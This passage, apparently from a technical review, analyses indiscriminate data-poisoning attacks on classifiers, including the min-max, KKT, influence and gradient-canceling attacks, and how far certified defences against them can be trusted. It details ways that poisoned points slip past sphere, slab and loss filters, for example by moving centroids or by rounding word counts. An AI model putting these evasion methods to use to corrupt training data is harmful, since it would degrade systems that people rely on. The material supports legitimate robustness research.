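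(regret + total clean loss of the target − total clean loss of the clean model) / (γT),

where γ is a constant for the given target and task. For a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty, the regret grows only like log T, so the distance shrinks towards zero. A target with a low clean training loss takes fewer points to reach. The clean training loss thus still matters, as the price of a model and no longer as a measure of the harm it does.

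The same reasoning gives a minimum price. For the target to win in training, the poisoned points must make up for its extra loss on the clean data, and each point can contribute only so much. Without a penalty, the number of poisoned points must be at least

(total clean loss of the target − total clean loss of θ) / (largest loss difference between θ and the target on any point)

for every alternative model θ. In the group example, the target has a total clean loss of 40, the clean model has none, and a flipped copy can contribute at most 2. The attacker therefore needs at least 20 copies, and with 21 the group is lost. This limit requires no assumption about test data, but it covers only one target model. Another model might do the same harm at a lower price.

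Suya and colleagues tested the attack on the Adult census dataset, which has 15,682 training examples. They divided the data into 20 clusters and targeted the low-income people in three of them. The SVM trained on clean data classified all of these people correctly. With 1,866 to 2,163 poisoned points, 12–14% of the clean data, accuracy on the targeted groups fell to 0.5% or less. The computed minimum was at least 86% of the number used, so the attack used close to the fewest points that could produce those models. These experiments used no filter, and the attacker knew all the training data. The attack retrains the model once per added point, though adding two copies at a time on MNIST-1-7 roughly halved the running time with little loss of effect.

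All three methods give the attacker something to use under any Q. None gives the defender an upper bound on the damage.

### The shift that the defender creates

A filter can cause a distribution shift by itself. The defender trains on the clean points that pass the filter, but the model must then handle the whole distribution, including the kinds of examples that the filter removed. Step (iii) assumes that this mismatch makes no difference.

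Removing outliers from the training data often has little effect on the trained model. For example, removing examples whose margin is well above 1 does not change an SVM trained with a hard norm cap. A seven drawn with unusually thick strokes may be far from the average seven and still be easy to classify for a model trained on the other examples.

If a group of valid examples makes up 2% of the data and lies far from its class centroid, a filter that removes 5% of each class can remove the whole group. The model then learns nothing about the group. If its loss on the group is 5.0, the group contributes 0.10 to the loss under D, and 2.5 under a Q in which the group makes up half the data. The thresholds of about 30% in the 2017 paper can remove much larger groups.

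Even the milder threshold discards many genuine examples. At ε = 0.03, an attacker adds 124 e-mails to Enron's 4,137. A filter that removes 5% of the total discards about 213 e-mails, all of them genuine if every poisoned e-mail evades the filter.

With a fixed filter, a defender can replace step (iii) with an inequality. They compute the minimax loss using only the clean points that pass the filter, still dividing by n, which bounds those points' contribution to the clean training loss. They then add the most that the discarded points could contribute, which is their share of the clean data times 1 + ρR. At ρR = 10, this adds 0.55 if the filter discards 5% of the clean data and 3.3 if it discards 30%, so the bound is too loose to be useful unless the cap of 1 + ρR on each point's loss is tight.

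Steinhardt and colleagues propose their bound as a way to compare defences, but leaving the term out biases that comparison towards stricter filters. A stricter filter shrinks the feasible set and can only lower M, because M is computed as if the defender kept every clean point. Judged by M alone, the strictest filter would be best, however much clean data it removed. A fair comparison also requires training a model only on the clean points that pass the filter and measuring its loss on all the clean data.

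## How tight the bound was in experiments

Even when training loss and test loss agree exactly, the bound can be far above the harm an attack does, because it also counts the losses on the poisoned points. This slack is largest when the trained model does not fit those points.

### Poison that the model does not fit

Take two hypothetical attacks at ε = 0.03, with no generalisation gap and no distribution shift:

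| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training loss | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average poisoned loss | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Combined training loss | 0.25 | 0.215 |
| Test loss | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A min-max attacker prefers attack X to attack Y, although Y causes twice the test loss. A bound of 0.25 is valid for both attacks, but 0.15 of X's total training loss comes from its own poisoned points.

Training leaves poisoned points unfitted when fitting them would raise the loss on clean data too much. Fitting X's points perfectly would lower the combined loss by 0.03 × 5.0 = 0.15, so the defender's model will not do it if the clean training loss would rise by more than that. At ε = 0.3, fitting the same points would lower the combined loss by 1.5, and the model would probably fit them. The slack is therefore mainly a problem at small poisoned fractions, which Koh and colleagues consider the realistic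 ones. Their main experiments allow at most 3% poison.

Their remedy is the decoy parameters, which they get by training on the clean data plus label-flipped copies of test examples, chosen by their loss under the clean model. An informal argument suggests that such a decoy will still fit the clean data. If there are m flipped copies, then, leaving the penalty aside,

clean loss of the decoy ≤ clean loss of the clean model + (m/n) · (average loss of the clean model on the flipped copies).

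The last term is small if there are few copies and the clean model already has a low loss on them. But on Enron, Koh and colleagues tried from about 466 copies (11% of the clean data) to about 32,000 (nearly eight times the clean data). This argument is of little use for the larger numbers of copies.

At each step, the improved attack looks for the point with the highest loss under the current model, among points whose loss under the decoy is at most 0.25. If training ends at the decoy, the slack at ε = 0.03 is at most 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.0075, compared with 0.15 for attack X.

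On Enron, the min-max attack raised test error from 2.9% (clean) to 10.0% without decoys and 23.7% with them. The 10.0% was measured under the filter that removes high-loss points, so the comparison mixes two benefits of the decoys. They steer the attacker towards points that the model will fit, and they help those points get past the filter.

The second benefit depends on predicting the defender's training correctly. When the defender made only one pass of stochastic gradient descent, or used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss, the attacks still worked against the other filters, but the high-loss filter reduced the damage considerably.

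### Image data with an oracle filter

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested their bound on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, using an SVM and a filter that combined the sphere and slab defences based on the true centroids. At ε = 0.3, U* was below 0.1 on both datasets. The attack from Algorithm 1 reached a combined training loss almost equal to U*, as Proposition 1 predicts.

The slack from poisoned points the model did not fit was also small, except at low ε. The trained model fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, so the clean training loss was also close to U*. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that any point that can pass this filter is easy to fit without harming the rest of the model.

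They then measured test error under three attacks: their own, gradient ascent on the test loss, and copies of clean examples with flipped labels. The highest error at any ε up to 0.3 was 4%. Most of the remaining gap between 4% and the bound probably comes from using hinge loss to bound error. Without poison, the MNIST-1-7 model had a test hinge loss of 0.03 and an error of 1%.

The introduction of the 2017 paper also gives certified upper bounds of 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish, without deriving them. They are most likely the values of U* at ε = 0.3, about 0.07 and 0.10, read as error rates. Reading U* this way is legitimate, but the percentages then depend on the same approximations as U*. The 4%, by contrast, is the worst result among the attacks tried, so a stronger attack could exceed it.

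The gradient attack is the only one of the three that directly targets test loss, so it is the only one that could have exploited overfitting on purpose. It raised both training and test loss less than Algorithm 1's attack did, apparently because it got stuck in local optima. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence that step (i) holds for every attack on these datasets.

### Image data with poisoned centroids

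The results changed when the defender estimated the centroids from the combined data. At ε = 0.3, Steinhardt and colleagues' attack had these effects on test data:

| Dataset | Hinge loss before | Hinge loss after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1% | 22% |

The 7% certificate covers only a fixed feasible set, and here the poison moved the set, so an error of 40% does not contradict it. Suppose each class has half the clean points, and the attacker places all the poison at one location in one class. At ε = 0.3, the poison makes up 37.5% of that class and pulls the estimated centroid 37.5% of the way towards itself. A sphere of radius r around the estimated centroid then admits poison up to 1.6r from the clean centroid. At ε = 0.03, the limit is only 1.06r.

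Moving a centroid also rotates the slab, because the line between the two centroids sets the slab's orientation. In the MNIST-1-7 attack, this rotation let the attacker place points well outside the original feasible set. With ε at or below 0.05, the attacker could not move the centroids far enough to do this, and the worst-case training loss was at most 0.12.

Koh and colleagues saw the same effect with their influence attack on MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.3. The attack raised test error by 1.1 percentage points when the attacker planned for the original feasible set, and by 7.5 points when the attacker updated the feasible set after each round.

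Computing a bound for moving centroids requires an extra approximation. Steinhardt and colleagues show that, for a given model, the attacker needs at most four locations, two per class. Within a class, the attacker can move all the points with positive hinge loss to their average without changing the total loss or the centroid, and can do the same with the zero-loss points. The zero-loss points don't directly add to the attacker's objective, but they can help shift the centroids.

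An outer loop tries random ways of dividing the poison among four locations. For each division, a solver finds the best four locations, and the loop keeps the highest loss found. Random search can miss the best division, so the computed maximum and the bound may both be too low. This error could occur even if training and test loss were identical.

A later result on Dogfish is harder to interpret. The influence attack of Koh and colleagues used a tenth as much poison (ε = 0.03) as the oracle experiment but raised the test error to 8%, twice the highest error in that experiment. Hinge loss was at least 1.7 times the error in all four measurements in the table of poisoned and unpoisoned models. If that ratio held here, an error of 8% would mean a hinge loss of at least about 0.14, which is above the bound of 0.1 for the oracle case at ε = 0.3.

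The later filters were probably weaker, which could explain the difference. They removed only 5% of each class and used estimated centroids, and Koh and colleagues tested each filter separately. But Dogfish has more features than training examples, so overfitting could also have caused some of the damage.

### Text data

On Enron and IMDB, the bound was much higher than the training loss that the attack achieved. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the gap to two approximations, which they needed because word counts must be whole numbers. They drop this requirement when computing the bound, so U* covers documents with fractional word counts, which no attacker could submit. The second approximation is in the attack, which needs real documents. On Enron, they use an integer solver that may miss the best document. IMDB is too large for this, so they find a fractional document and round it at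 random.

Rounding word counts to integers can push a poisoned point outside the defender's filter. Suppose a fractional document contains 100 words, each with a count of 0.1, and the class centroid is close to zero. The document's distance from the centroid is about √(100 × 0.01) = 1. If each count becomes 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the rounded document contains about ten words and lies about √10, or 3.2, from the centroid. Its expected score is unchanged, but a sphere filter that only just admits the fractional document will reject the rounded one. The 2017 attack allows for this by using a conservative radius, which also weakens the attack.

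A mismatch between training and test loss cannot have caused this gap, because both ends are training losses. The true minimax loss lies between them. A better solver could raise the lower end, and a bound restricted to real documents could lower the upper end.

The attack still raised test error on IMDB from 12% to 23% with 3% poison, despite the oracle filter. Koh and colleagues later reached 29.2% at the same ε with the improved min-max attack. They limit the expected squared distance after rounding instead of using a conservative radius, and they repeat each rounded point two or three times to keep the poison concentrated. Their filters also differed from the 2017 oracle, so better rounding may explain only part of the improvement.

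### Min-max against attacks that use the test loss

The min-max attack, which maximises training loss, caused more error than attacks that pursue test loss directly, which suggests that training loss was not a poor guide to test loss in these experiments. On Enron at ε = 0.03, the min-max attack reached 23.7% error, the KKT attack 22.5% and the influence attack 18.3%, taking the lowest error across five filters for each attack. On IMDB, min-max reached 29.2% and KKT 27.8%.

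These results show that maximising training loss can produce a strong attack, but they are poor evidence that the proxy works on its own. The decoys bring test data back into the min-max attack, which reached only 10.0% without them. The KKT attack uses the same decoys and does nearly as well. The gap is 1.2 percentage points, or about 12 of the 1,035 test e-mails, and Koh and colleagues note that random rounding adds noise to the results.

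The influence attack is also a weak benchmark. Updating the feasible set during the attack raises the error it causes from 18.3% to about 21%, and it may still miss better solutions because it is a local search. The lower error could reflect the difficulty of optimising test loss more than any advantage of optimising training loss.

Picking the luckiest decoy does not seem to explain the min-max result, because the first decoy already gave 23.0% error against the sphere defence. It is still unclear how much the attack gained from knowing these particular test e-mails. To find out, an attacker could build and select the decoys using a separate sample from the same distribution, then measure the error on the original test set. An error near 23.7% would show that the attack does not depend on quirks of the test set.

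### Why some datasets are easier to poison

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared four attacks on SVMs without any filter: influence, KKT, min-max and an attack with a target model. At ε = 0.03, the four attacks usually did similar damage on a given dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets.

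To explain the variation, they look at the scores that the clean model gives. They measure the separation between the average scores of the two classes, the standard deviation of scores within a class, and the width of the range of scores that poisoned points can have. They report two ratios, computed on test examples that the clean model classifies correctly:

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase in error (points) | Separation / standard deviation | Separation / width |
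|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without 3% of its e-mails, those near the boundary | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Clean error is a poor predictor of vulnerability to poisoning. Adult, a census dataset, has the highest clean error, but poisoning raises it only a little. The reduced Enron dataset has the lowest clean error, and its error rises the most.

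A one-dimensional model in the same paper shows why separation and width matter. Each of the two classes follows a bell curve, the attacker can place points anywhere between −u and u, and the classifier has a weight of 1 or −1 plus an adjustable offset. Suya and colleagues prove that an optimal attack needs only positive points at −u and negative points at u.

Suppose the class centres are at −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the attacker divides the poison equally between the two kinds, the poison's average loss is 1 + u under the correct weight and zero under the reversed one. Reversing the weight therefore lowers the defender's loss on the poison by ε(1 + u) and raises the clean loss by about 1.80. At ε = 0.03, the weight reverses once u reaches about 59, and the error jumps to 97.7%. Below that point, the best attack can only shift the boundary, which raises the error from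 2.28% to 2.31%. If the class centres are closer together, at −0.25 and 0.25, the weight reverses once u reaches about 15.

In the same example, poison that the model does not fit can make the bound much looser. At u = 58, just before the reversal, the equally divided attack has a clean loss of 0.20 and adds 0.03 × 59 = 1.77 from the poisoned points. The minimax loss is therefore at least 1.97, although no attack can raise the error above 2.31%.

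For general distributions, Suya and colleagues prove that the error is at most the clean model's expected loss plus ε times the highest loss a feasible point could have under that model. This bound is essentially U(θ) evaluated at the clean model, with the distribution in place of the sample. If we scale the weights so that the class averages score 1 and −1, the width is about 8.7 on MNIST-1-7 and 200 on Enron. At ε = 0.03, the second term is at most about 0.29 on MNIST-1-7 and 6.0 on Enron. Even 0.29 is loose, since the attacks raised the error on MNIST-1-7 to only 3.6%. A model chosen to minimise U(θ) could give a tighter bound.

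A filter helps by narrowing the range of possible scores. When Suya and colleagues added the sphere and slab defences on Enron, the ratio of separation to width rose from 0.01 to 0.11, and the error under poisoning fell from 34.8% to 28.8%. The filtered Enron data had a better ratio than unfiltered Dogfish, but the attack raised its error by 25.6 points, compared with 7.9 on Dogfish. The filter barely changed Enron's other ratio, which stayed at 1.18. The high bounds on text data in 2017 may therefore have reflected real vulnerability as well as loose relaxations. Steinhardt and colleagues gave a similar explanation for IMDB, saying that its many irrelevant words enlarge the feasible set without moving the classes apart.

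Suya and colleagues stress that their comparison across datasets shows correlation, not causation. In a preliminary test on MNIST-1-7, however, gradually changing one factor while holding the other fixed also gradually changed the vulnerability.

They also prove a theorem for finite samples. It compares the test error under the best attack on a sample with the test error under the best attack on the whole distribution. Suppose the sample is large enough that, with high probability, the average loss of every model is within a of its expected loss. Suppose also that the error changes by at most K for each unit change in the weights. With a convex loss and a penalty of strength λ, the two test errors then differ by at most

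2K · √(a/λ).

The theorem holds even if the attacker sees the sample, because its first condition covers every model at once. For linear classifiers with a bounded hinge loss, a shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the limit takes 16 times as much data. With Enron's λ of 0.09 and K = 1, a limit of 5 percentage points requires a to be about 0.00006, which is far smaller than 4,137 e-mails can achieve. The theorem does not cover the one-dimensional model, because that model has no penalty.

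The theorem supports using idealised distributions to study attacks on large samples. But it compares two test errors, so it does not show how close a poisoned model's training loss is to its test loss.

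## Neural networks that can fit every training point

A large neural network can often fit every clean and poisoned example. Its training loss on the combined data is then close to zero under almost any attack, while its loss on new data may be low or as high as random guessing would give.

### What remains of the bound

Step (i) can now be wrong by the full size of the test loss, because the clean training loss is near zero for good and bad models alike. Step (ii) still holds but is almost an equality, so it has no slack to offset an error in step (i). Step (iii) can leave out a further loss, because the idealised model θ̃ fits every clean example, while the defender's real model never trained on the clean examples that the filter removed and may get them wrong.

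It is possible to work out the minimax loss M for an extremely flexible network. Suppose the network can give any score to any input, and no two clean examples share the same features but have different labels. An attacker can still create a conflict by adding an exact copy of a clean example with the label flipped. If the score favours the original label by s, the two examples have a total hinge loss of

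max(0, 1 − s) + max(0, 1 + s),

which is at least 2. Copying εn different examples therefore forces the combined training loss up to 2ε. No attack can force it higher, because some network fits all the clean examples with scores of exactly +1 or −1 and gives every other input a score in between. Its loss is zero on the clean data and at most 2 on any poisoned point, so U(θ) is at most 2ε.

At ε = 0.03, M is therefore at most 0.06 for every such dataset, including one whose labels come from coin flips. Treated as a certificate, 0.06 would guarantee at most 6% error on labels that no model can predict more than half the time. If the filter excludes exact copies with flipped labels and the poisoned points don't contradict each other, M falls to zero, which is no more informative than 0.06.

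### When training misses the minimum

Non-convexity also breaks the bound, because training a network may stop short of the global minimum on which M is based. Suppose M is 0.05 and an attack leads training to a model with a combined loss of 0.30, all of it on clean examples. The test loss could then be 0.30 even if the model generalises perfectly.

A defender can detect this failure in a particular training run by measuring the high training loss. If a network fits every training point, its training loss is near zero and the defender has no such warning. Since loss cannot be negative, a near-zero value shows that training has almost reached the global minimum. Large networks may therefore avoid the optimisation problem and still have a test loss far above M.

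Non-convexity also makes U(θ) harder to compute. For a network, the search for the worst feasible point may stop at a local maximum, and the computed U(θ) would then be too low to serve as an upper bound.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that networks with the same training accuracy can have very different test accuracy. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with the random ones.

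They also replaced only some of the labels, which is closer to poisoning, although it changes existing examples rather than adding new ones. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

With a penalty on the weights, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random labels, but AlexNet did not. Fitting arbitrary labels also does not require a huge network. Zhang and his co-authors constructed a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters that can fit any labelling of n examples with d features. For MNIST-1-7, that is 26,798 parameters.

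For networks like these, Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum, and the resulting bound is useless. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the experiments show that a useful bound needs information beyond the architecture, such as margins, norms or the geometry of the data. The paper cautions that they do not show that deep networks fail to generalise.

PAC-Bayes bounds use information of this kind and have given non-trivial guarantees for networks trained on problems of MNIST's size. They apply to a network drawn at random from a distribution Q, usually centred on the trained weights. The allowance for the generalisation gap grows with the divergence of Q from a distribution P that the defender chose before seeing the data. Like the norm-based bound for linear classifiers, the guarantee covers every Q at once, so it holds even if the attacker has seen the clean sample.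 But poisoning may move Q further from P and enlarge the allowance. A certificate against all attacks would need a limit on how far any attack could move the weights.

### Good generalisation before an attack

After the random-label experiments, many researchers tried to restrict their bounds to the models that training produces. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found serious limits to this approach. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, updating the weights after every example. At the rates they measured, quadrupling the training set cut the test error by about 45% but made the published bounds at least 2.5 times larger.

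They also constructed a linear example in which the approach provably fails. Each input has a short signal part, which points in opposite directions for the two classes, and a long noise part in a very large number of random dimensions. Training takes a single step from zero and sets the weights to the sum of yx over the examples. If there are 1,000 noise dimensions per training example, the margins come out as follows:

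| | From the signal | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

A training example's noise adds 32 to its margin because the weights include that noise. On new data the noise mostly cancels out, so the model classifies almost every example correctly. But it misclassifies all the examples with reversed noise, even though they have the same distribution as an ordinary sample. A two-sided uniform bound must hold for every typical sample paired with every model that training produces, so it must allow a gap of nearly 1.

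This result does not by itself show a danger to the defender, because the gap is between a low expected error and a high error on one unusual sample. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their theorem would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, and that uniform convergence might still work with explicit regularisation.

Good generalisation on clean data does not protect against poisoning, as a small change to that example shows. Suppose there are 10,000 clean examples and the attacker adds 300 points (ε = 0.03). The added points have no noise, and their signal is 67 times as long as usual and points the wrong way for their label. Together they outweigh the clean signal about two to one, so the signal's contribution to every clean margin changes from 4 to about −4. The clean training examples still have margins of about 28 because of their own noise, and the poisoned points have margins of about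 270. Combined training loss is therefore zero, as it was before the attack. New examples have margins of about −4, so nearly all of them are misclassified.

A sphere defence would not remove the poisoned points, because they lie closer to their class centroid (about 1.4) than clean examples do (about 5.7). A slab defence based on the true centroids would remove them, because clean examples do not vary along the line between the classes.

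Many weight vectors have zero loss on the clean data in this example. When the data are a random sample, the training rule selects a good one, but 3% poison is enough to make the same rule select a terrible one. M does not reflect this difference, because it depends only on the lowest achievable loss, not on which of the tied models training selects.

The usual explanation for why large networks generalise well despite a perfect fit is that training favours the simplest of the models that fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that no theorem yet connects the simplicity of a single model to good performance on new data. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models. A guarantee against poisoning would need more than such a theorem, because the usual theory assumes that training examples are independent draws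 from one distribution, and the attacker's examples are not.

### Data altered to be unlearnable

With "unlearnable" data, a low training loss goes together with a high test error by design. The person who makes the changes may be the data's owner, who wants to publish photographs without letting others train useful models on them. Error-minimising noise, a 2021 method by Huang and colleagues, adds a small perturbation σᵢ to each training image and chooses the perturbations to make training easy:

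min over w, min over σ of the total loss on (xᵢ + σᵢ, yᵢ), with a cap on the size of each σᵢ.

Here w stands for the network's weights. The network learns a strong link between perturbations and labels, which is useless on images without perturbations.

Lu and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network. They compared it with a version of their own attack that does the opposite and maximises the training loss that the defender minimises. The table gives test accuracy by the share of training images altered:

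| | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations that lower training loss | 94.95% | 94.38% | 93.10% | 91.90% | 86.85% | 19.93% |
| Perturbations that raise training loss | 94.95% | 93.22% | 92.80% | 91.85% | 85.77% | 16.65% |

Attackers with opposite aims for the training loss thus caused almost the same collapse in test accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because the second method did not explicitly limit the size of its perturbations. Lu and colleagues measured accuracy here, not training loss, but the first method is explicitly designed to produce a low training loss.

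The original certificate does not cover this attack, because Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the clean points. When every image has changed, step (ii) fails because the combined training loss no longer includes the losses on the original clean examples. The model probably does badly on the original images too, so step (i) might hold approximately if the defender could measure the loss on them.

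The damage also depends on altering almost all the training images. When 80% of them are altered, accuracy falls by only about 8 percentage points. When Lu and colleagues used error-minimising noise as an ordinary poisoning attack, adding altered images at ε = 0.03, accuracy fell by 0.19 points on ResNet-18 and 0.44 on a smaller network. Unlearnable data therefore show how misleading training loss can be, but they don't show that an attacker who can add only a few points could do the same harm.

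### Attacks that use held-out data

For attacks that only add points, Lu and colleagues return to a two-level problem. They treat it as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker, as leader, moves first and a follower responds. The attacker tries to raise the loss on held-out validation data from the training distribution and does not need the test set.

The attack estimates how each change to the poison would alter the trained weights, much as the influence attack does. It uses a second neural network to produce all the poisoned images in a single pass, rather than moving the points one by one. This network takes clean images and their labels as input, and the labels stay unchanged. The attacker adjusts the network's weights once for every 20 training steps the defender takes, so the running time does not grow with the number of poisoned points.

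At ε = 0.03, this attack reduced accuracy on the full ten-digit MNIST dataset by 2.79 percentage points for logistic regression, 1.50 for a fully connected network and 1.11 for a convolutional network. When the attacker used the shared training objective instead, accuracy fell by 0.02 points for logistic regression and rose by 0.03 for the fully connected network and 0.42 for the convolutional network. As with linear classifiers, the attacker can raise the combined loss through the poisoned points alone.

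The new version of the min-max attack had almost no effect on logistic regression, but the original version reduced its accuracy by 2.55 points. The near-zero effect therefore probably reflects the optimisation method more than the objective. Against the two networks, the original did no better than the new version.

The min-max attack remained weak against neural networks even with decoy parameters, lowering accuracy by only 0.22 and 0.06 points. Flipping labels, the usual way to produce a decoy, lowered these networks' accuracy by no more than 0.1 points, even with as many flipped examples as clean ones.

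The poisoned points did not stand out by their loss either. Removing the 3% of training points with the highest loss reduced the damage from 1.50 to 1.49 points on the fully connected network and from 1.11 to 1.10 on the convolutional network. Sever, a defence that looks for unusual gradients, did slightly better, reducing the damage to 1.32 and 0.98 points respectively.

### Which parameters an attacker can reach

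The small effects in 2022 could have meant that networks are hard to poison or that the attack was weak. To investigate this, Lu, Kamath and Yu (*Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023) directly changed a trained model's weights to reduce its accuracy, then looked for poisoned points that would make retraining produce those weights.

For target weights w, let g be the average gradient of the loss on the clean examples, and g_P the average on the poisoned ones. Training can settle at w only if

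g + ε · g_P = 0.

Their attack, Gradient Canceling, moves the poisoned points to bring this sum as close to zero as possible. It extends the KKT attack to other losses and to neural networks.

The equation also gives a minimum poisoned fraction. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss and no penalty, when both sides are dotted with w, a poisoned point with a margin below 1 contributes minus its margin. Each point can therefore offset at most 1, so ε must be at least w·g, the rate at which the clean training loss rises as all the weights grow in proportion. In the one-weight example with ten clean points, a target of θ = −0.05 has w·g = 0.05, so the attacker needs ε of at least 0.05. A single poisoned point (ε = 0.1) can push the weight no further than −0.1, which agrees with the jump to θ = −1/t once t passes 10. With the logistic loss, each point can offset at most about 0.28, and the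 threshold τ is about 3.6 · w·g.

For linear classifiers, if the attacker may place points anywhere, reaching the threshold is also sufficient. For networks it is necessary but may not be enough, and a zero gradient does not guarantee that training will end up at w. Lu and colleagues tested networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points:

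| Model and data | Clean accuracy | 2022 attack, ε = 0.03 | 2023 attack, ε = 0.03 | 2023 attack, ε = 0.1 | 2023 attack, ε = 1 | Weights changed directly | Reported τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 70.87 | 1.15 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.04% | 1.50 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 20.03 | 2.48 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 24.78 | 0.98 |
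| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 21.69 | 1.29 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 24.77 | 1.08 |

The earlier attack had missed poison that was much more harmful, but part of the gain came from placing points outside the normal range of the data. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned MNIST images to the range of the clean ones, the damage at ε = 0.03 fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points for the convolutional network and from 6.10 to 3.25 for the fully connected one.

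The reported values of τ use the constant for two classes, which Lu and colleagues found predicted better in practice. The limit they proved for many classes is about four times lower on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and eleven times lower on TinyImageNet. It is roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for these targets, so none of them was exactly reachable at ε = 0.03. The attack still caused heavy damage by producing models other than the targets. The threshold applies only to one target model, as does the minimum number of points that Suya and colleagues computed, and does not limit the harm an attack can do.

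It also gives no protection against overfitting. Clean examples that the target classifies correctly lower w·g, and only misclassified ones can raise it. With the logistic loss, a target that classifies every clean training example correctly has a negative threshold. For a binary linear classifier with unrestricted inputs, any positive amount of poison is then enough to reach that target, however badly the target performs on new data.

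### Certificates that do not use training loss

One way to certify a network is to bound its weights throughout training. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* computes a range for each weight that contains every value training could produce under any attack within a given budget. The ranges start at the known initial weights. At each step, the method bounds the gradient over all weights within the current ranges and all allowed changes to the current batch, then uses that bound to widen the ranges. If the attacker can insert arbitrary points, the defender must also clip each example's gradient to limit its influence.

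The final weight ranges give a lower limit on test accuracy. A test example is certified if every combination of weights within the ranges labels it correctly. The limit does not require training to reach a global minimum or the gap between training and test loss to be small. The ranges do not depend on the test set, so certified accuracy on a random test set differs from certified accuracy on new data only by sampling error.

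However, the weight ranges can become very wide. Suppose the step size is 0.1, the batch size is 100, each gradient component is clipped to between −1 and 1, and the attacker can replace one example per batch. Each step can then shift a weight by up to 0.1 × 2/100 = 0.002, and 1,000 steps can shift it by 2, not counting the effect of earlier shifts on later gradients. The method also assumes the worst case for every weight at once, which no real attack could achieve. Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual, and they are weaker for problems with many classes. The computation typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

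In one experiment, the defender trained a network on trusted retinal scans, then retrained only its final dense layer on data that included a new, possibly poisoned class. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half from the new class. Certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch.

Levine and Feizi's partition-based voting changes the training procedure instead. The defender divides the data into separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part, and takes a vote among the models for each prediction. An added example can affect only one part and therefore only one vote. If 1,800 of 3,000 models vote for one digit and 1,200 for another, 299 added examples cannot change the result, no matter how closely each model fits its own data.

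In a comparison on MNIST with flipped labels, voting with 3,000 models certified at least as much accuracy as the weight-range method at every attack size. Voting also needed 3,000 times the storage of a single model. Dividing MNIST's 60,000 training images among 3,000 models leaves only 20 for each, and harder tasks may need far more images per model.
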